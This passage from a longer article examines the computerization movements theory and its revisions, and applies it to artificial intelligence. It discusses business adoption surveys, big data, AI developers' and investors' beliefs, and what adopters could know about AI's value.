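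Kling and Iacono would have recognized this confidence in results that had not yet appeared. But AI is cheap to try, and a sensible manager might well pay for a few subscriptions before knowing whether they were worth it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American executives and found that most firms used AI only lightly, mainly through subscriptions. Baslandze and colleagues also found gains in labor productivity, which came mainly from innovation and higher demand. In the March 2026 version of the paper, the gains were largest in finance and highly skilled services.

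A New Zealand government survey of nearly 10,000 businesses had more favorable results. Xinhua's *New Zealand businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026), published on November 26, reports that 52 percent of them used AI. Almost 60 percent of the users said it had made their workers more productive, and nearly 90 percent said it had not changed how many people they employed. The productivity and employment figures cover only firms that use AI and are more recent than those of Yotzov and colleagues, so the two surveys do not necessarily conflict.

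British firms also report few job losses from AI. In the Office for National Statistics (ONS) survey of June 2026, only 4 percent of businesses using AI said it had reduced their headcount, according to The Next Web. In July, ONS statisticians inferred in *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026) that AI had not yet transformed most of the firms that had adopted it.

Executives' opinions deserve some caution, since many of the New York managers believed in savings that Gimlin and Rule could not find. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a working paper for an association of chambers of commerce, Colajanni (2026) compared AI adoption with labor productivity across Europe from 2021 to 2025. Productivity was higher where adoption was higher, especially for image recognition and the automation of business processes. This does not show that AI raised productivity, because Yotzov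 and colleagues found that more productive firms were more likely to use AI in the first place.

Researchers know less about how firms decide to adopt AI, but management seems to matter. In *More than Just Plug & Play*, Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (September 2026) reported that AI adoption in Britain was more closely associated with good management practices than the adoption of other technologies was. Firms that were good at setting targets were especially likely to adopt AI. The Bennett School of Public Policy (April 2026) had described a similar pattern using management scores from 2023, but did not claim that AI had improved productivity.

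A firm that sets clear targets can more easily judge whether a new tool helps meet them, so this pattern fits the efficiency model. It also fits new institutionalism, because a well-managed firm may be quick to notice what other well-managed firms are doing.

Firms that hold back from AI often have a sound economic reason. The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions AI adoption plans* lists among the obstacles that managers have not identified a use for AI in their business. The government also wants Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, a goal for how much AI firms use rather than how much they gain from it.

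## Later revisions of the theory and its use for artificial intelligence

### What counts as a movement

Scholars who took up the theory after 1988 disagreed about the word "movement." Gimlin and Rule preferred "collective behavior," a term sociologists use for crowds, crazes and panics. They compared the theory with the work of the French writer Jacques Ellul, who argued in 1954 that modern people share a way of thinking in which every new technology creates needs that only more technology can meet. People can share this way of thinking without being members of a movement.

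A researcher can check for a craze by counting purchases to see whether they soar and then collapse, and for a movement by looking for associations, leaders and money. Enthusiasm for computing lasted for decades, much longer than most crazes, and professional associations helped to sustain it, so "movement" seems the better word for the advocates. "Collective behavior" may still suit some of the buyers, such as the New York contractor who got a word processor because it was "the thing to do."

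Hara and Rosenbaum kept the term "computerization movement" but criticized Kling and Iacono's use of it in three ways. They thought the theory was biased towards organizations. A programmer working at home wrote BitTorrent, a program for sharing files directly between users' computers, and it spread without any employer adopting it. They also thought the division into general and specific movements was too crude, because it classed every movement except the Internet as specific. Finally, they thought Kling and Iacono had overemphasized utopian belief, because the people in some movements, such as spammers and virus writers, do not want to improve society.

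To find a better classification, they took a list of 34 movements from the call for papers for a 2005 workshop, removed some and added others, and ended up with 41. Each separately placed every movement on five scales, and then they discussed their differences until they agreed.

| Scale | Example near one end | Example near the other |
|---|---|---|
| Where people use the technology | Inside organizations: knowledge management | Outside organizations: instant messaging |
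| Role of the market | Strong: online commerce | Weak: paperless courts |
| Reach | Wide: blogs | Narrow: networked computing for scientists |
| Technology | One device or program: instant messaging | Several linked together: online government services |
| Public reputation | Good: e-mail | Bad: identity theft |

Hara and Rosenbaum then used software to look for groups of cases with similar positions. Hacking and online stalking, for example, had very little in common with office computing and telecommuting. They concluded that no single test of success could fit all 41 cases. Sales are a fair test of online commerce but not of paperless courts. A very widespread technology may have succeeded when people stop noticing it, as happened with the telephone. For a movement inside companies, they suggested looking for new company policies, and for a disreputable one, new laws such as the American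 anti-spam act signed in 2003.

The last of these tests is odd, because a law against spam shows that spam had become a nuisance, not that spammers had got what they wanted. The positions on the scales also depend on two people's judgment and on when they made it. They disagreed at first about digital photography, which had once needed only a camera but by then also involved photo-sharing websites. Their main conclusion doesn't require exact positions, however, since a paperless court hasn't failed just because it makes no profit.

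Hara and Rosenbaum include spam and identity theft, so one could object that the concept now covers almost anything people do with computers. Identity thieves want money, and they do not try to educate the public or offer a vision of a new social order. Hara and Rosenbaum placed cases on the last scale according to what the public thought of them, which can differ greatly from what the participants believed. Hackers had a terrible reputation, but they also had their own magazine from 1984, held annual conferences and argued that information should be free. They fit Kling and Iacono's original definition fairly well, while identity thieves do not fit it at all. Hara and Rosenbaum were right that a movement can be disreputable, but if its members do not have to share a cause, "computerization movement" means no more than "computer use."

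### Government contracts, mortgages and big data

Davenport and Horton used the theory to explain why the British government kept hiring the same computer contractors. *The Economist* complained in 2004 that ambitious public projects kept running late and over budget, and then failed to deliver what the government had promised. A few large firms kept winning contracts even after paying fines for earlier work. Davenport and Horton suggest that rehiring these firms was less irrational than it looked if the government cared more about moving public work into private hands than about the quality of the service.

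They coined the term "ideology-artefact complex" for the chain of dealings that links a vision to an installed system. A minister's promise to "modernise" government becomes a policy paper, then a project proposal, then a contract and finally a program on a clerk's screen. Civil servants, consultants and suppliers all change it along the way. The project's promoters play down its risks and point to the contractors' experience. The clerks talk about the program's faults and how to get around them, but mostly to one another. The public hears the promoters, so a department can order a second system without learning much from the first. This helps explain how talk about a technology can misrepresent its use for years, as Iacono and Kling had said it could.

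The argument explains the repeat contracts less well. Davenport and Horton mention in a footnote that European Union rules prevented officials from considering a firm's past performance when they awarded public contracts. Large suppliers could also offer lower prices because they sold ready-made systems. An official who followed the rules and looked for a good price could have hired the same firms without any interest in privatization.

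Davenport and Horton also looked for organized opposition to computerized government and found mostly "counter-moves," small adjustments that staff make after a system is introduced. The social workers in Chattanooga made a counter-move when they ignored their shared client system.

Elliott and Kraemer's *Computerization Movements and Technology Diffusion* (2008) collected studies of movements from the mainframe era onwards, with the aim of tracing failures as well as successes. One chapter covers the personal digital assistant, a pocket computer that people bought with great excitement but often put away "into desk drawers," a phrase Tonkin quotes from the book. Another covers digital photography, which both amateurs and professionals took up. Photographers liked being able to edit images easily, but this caused problems for courts that relied on photographs as evidence.

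The chapter on mortgages describes automated underwriting, in which software assesses whether a borrower is likely to repay. Urquhart (2009), whose review shares the book's title, *Computerization Movements and Technology Diffusion*, notes that the chapter came out before the damage from subprime lending was apparent. The software may well have made loans cheaper to process. But its promoters emphasized productivity, and Urquhart observes that nobody challenged the fourth belief, that no one loses from computerization. The subprime crisis had many causes, and the software was at most one of them. Still, the case shows how the list of five beliefs can be useful. An economist who looked only at lenders' costs would have counted the software as a success without asking what happened to the borrowers, a question that checking the fourth belief would have raised.

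The list can also mislead, because it would probably fit many reformers with a technical remedy, whether or not the remedy was a good one. Urquhart applied it to open access, the campaign to make research articles free to read, and it fitted with hardly any changes, with for-profit publishers as the uncooperative people.

In the 2010s some scholars considered "big data," the collection and analysis of data sets too large for ordinary methods, another computerization movement. *Big data, bigger dilemmas* (Ekbia, Mattioli and colleagues, 2015) reports that all 150 delegates at an OECD meeting in February 2013 had heard the term, but only a tenth were prepared to define it. A vague term can help a movement, since a hospital and an advertising agency can both want big data even if they mean different things by it.

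Ekbia and colleagues thought the alliances between business, universities and government were the clearest sign of a movement. In 2007 Google, working with IBM and the National Science Foundation, began giving universities equipment, software and grants for teaching students to program large clusters of computers. By 2013 about 26 American universities offered courses related to big data, with support from technology companies. The companies also had a commercial motive, since Google needed programmers with these skills and IBM sold the products they would use. Kling and Iacono had said that vendors encouraged the enthusiasm for computing but didn't drive it, but here the vendors seem to have been near the center of the movement from the start.

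The theory was more useful to Ekbia and colleagues as a reason to compare the vision with the practice. Some enthusiasts expected patterns in data to replace theories about causes, but Ekbia and colleagues point out that a large enough data set will contain many meaningless patterns. They also describe a British program that sorted 2,000 Twitter messages a second into eight emotions. Its makers thought it could help calm civil unrest, but it was not obvious that football fans happy about a win felt the same emotion as royalists happy about a royal birth, or that Twitter's users were typical of the country.

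### The present push for artificial intelligence

Han, Gstrein and colleagues (2025), in *Every wave carries a sense of déjà vu*, extend the argument from big data to artificial intelligence. They compare the recent push for AI with selected earlier movements and find that each has an origin, gathers momentum, spreads and then affects society at large. They examine the visions behind big data and AI together because the infrastructure built for big data made AI more capable. They conclude that technical innovation is still central to the adoption of AI but that shared beliefs and ideals are "equally influential." In their view, these ideals have repeatedly mobilized people around AI while the technology has changed. They published a two-page *Correction* in September 2025.

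Image recognition illustrates the link between data and AI. In 2007 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began to assemble ImageNet, which grew to millions of labeled photographs from the web. She was convinced that programs would learn to recognize objects only if they had far more examples, though many colleagues doubted it. In 2012 a neural network trained on more than a million of the pictures had an error rate of about 15 percent in the annual ImageNet competition, compared with 26 percent for the next best entry. Li had acted on her conviction before this evidence existed, and the dataset she built helped to produce it. Han (2024), in *Is more data always better?*, was more cautious about data in science and discussed both the benefits and the pitfalls of accumulating it.

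The four stages fit AI less well than they fit the Internet. AI had plenty of momentum in the early 1980s, when Feigenbaum and McCorduck were promoting expert systems, but many of the companies that sold them failed within the decade. Japan ended its Fifth Generation project in the 1990s without the commercial success its planners had wanted. Anyone using the four stages as a forecast in 1985 would have expected AI to spread through society soon, and would have been wrong by more than thirty years. Hara and Rosenbaum allow for this by saying that a movement can falter, stagnate and revive. With that allowance, the stages cannot predict what a movement will do next, though they still describe its past.

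The stages also fit technologies that few people would call movements. An American supermarket scanned its first barcode in 1974. Other shops slowly followed, and barcodes eventually changed how retailers tracked their stock. That story has an origin, momentum, diffusion and social impact, but hardly any utopian writing. To show that ideals mattered to AI, a researcher would have to compare it with such cases as well as with earlier movements.

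Kling and Iacono wrote that the drive to computerize was partly economic and partly ideological, but they never said how large each part was, so calling the two "equally influential" goes further than they did. It is hard to see how anyone could measure the parts. If managers buy AI only when they are enthusiastic and a workable product exists, no one can calculate how much each contributed to the purchase.

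A further difficulty for the theory is that promoters' ideals have changed too little to explain why AI spread so much faster after 2022 than before. Han and colleagues describe how promoters in the 1980s were already promising that AI would help in medicine, at home and in the care of the elderly, and people make much the same promises today. But the technology had changed, and when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with a web browser could try it for free and form an opinion in a few minutes.

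Ideals better explain why the technology existed by then. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory meant to benefit humanity without having to earn a return, and its backers pledged a billion dollars when it had nothing to sell. At that stage it resembled a movement organization more than a firm, though it later became one of the industry's largest vendors. Kling and Iacono wrote mainly about what persuaded people to buy computers, but in the case of AI their theory may better explain what persuaded people to fund the research.

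In 2007 Hara and Rosenbaum classed AI as a narrow movement, known mostly to specialists, and described it as being in research and development and not yet commercially marketed. The second description was doubtful even then, since companies had sold expert systems in the 1980s. Today AI programs write software, draft legal documents and prove theorems, and most of the firms in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues were using AI by early 2026. Hara and Rosenbaum would now have to move AI to the wide end of one of their scales and the commercial end of another.

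AI would also pass most of their tests of success. The public recognizes it, it has more than enough users, companies have policies about it, and in 2024 the European Union passed a law to regulate it. But these tests don't measure whether a movement has brought about the better society its advocates wanted. Personal computers would pass them all too, though most of their owners did not share the hobbyists' hope of taking power away from institutions.

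### Which of the five beliefs AI developers hold

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, is hard to fit into the theory because he writes about AI with both great hope and alarm. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggested that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He holds the first of the five beliefs, that computers are central to a reformed world.

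Amodei still holds the second belief, that better computers can reform society further, but only conditionally. In 2023 he and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That September, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Someone who thought that every improvement in AI automatically improved society would have no reason to pause.

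The third belief, that more computing is better than less, has gained a technical meaning since the 1980s. In 2020 Amodei and other researchers at OpenAI found that language models predicted text more accurately, by a regular amount, as developers used more computing power to train them. That gave developers a sound reason to want more computers. But it did not show that AI belongs in every classroom and courtroom, which is closer to what Kling and Iacono meant.

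Amodei rejects the fourth belief, that no one loses from computerization. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. Feigenbaum and McCorduck, by contrast, had promised plenty for everyone. Kling and Iacono's list does not account for an advocate who predicts that many people will lose.

The fifth belief, that uncooperative people are the main obstacle, is easier to find among investors. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the technology investor Marc Andreessen wrote that more technology could solve any material problem and that slowing AI down would lead to deaths. He also listed enemies, mostly ideas and institutions, that he blamed for holding technology back. Andreessen is much closer to Kling and Iacono's typical advocate than Amodei is. Younger technologists may be closer too. Urquhart used to show computer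 science students a similar list of assumptions, and most looked puzzled that anyone could doubt them.

Amodei's warnings seem more likely to be sincere than to be advertising. They may help sell AI, since a manager who hears that it could replace half of all junior staff also hears that it can do their work. But that is a poor explanation for the warnings about extinction, which give a customer no reason to buy, or for a commitment that could delay the company's own products. The hopes and the warnings both rest on the assumption that AI will determine what kind of society people live in, which Kling had found among utopians and anti-utopians alike. Hara and Rosenbaum were thinking of spammers when they suggested that a movement need not be utopian, but their suggestion is helpful here too.

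### What adopters knew

Many arguments about AI confuse whether it works with whether a particular adopter had evidence that it would. The New York contractor's planning program turned out to be useful, but he had bought it only to satisfy his clients. Similarly, AI's present abilities do not show that a firm that bought it in 2023 had good reason to.

In 2023, a judge fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer who used ChatGPT told the court he had assumed it was a kind of super search engine. In Iacono and Kling's terms, he had interpreted a new technology through an old technological action frame. Search engines find existing documents, so it did not occur to him that the cases might be made up.

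A programmer can judge AI's results more easily than a school can, because a program written by AI passes or fails its tests within minutes. A school that buys an AI tutor may wait years to learn whether its pupils know more mathematics, and even then it may not be able to separate the tutor's effect from the teacher's. If the theory is right, the school will rely more than the programmer on what journalists, officials and other schools say about AI.

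People can misjudge how much a technology helps them even when they use it themselves. In 2025 the research group METR asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they estimated that it had made them 20 percent faster. AI has improved a great deal since then and may well save the same programmers time today.
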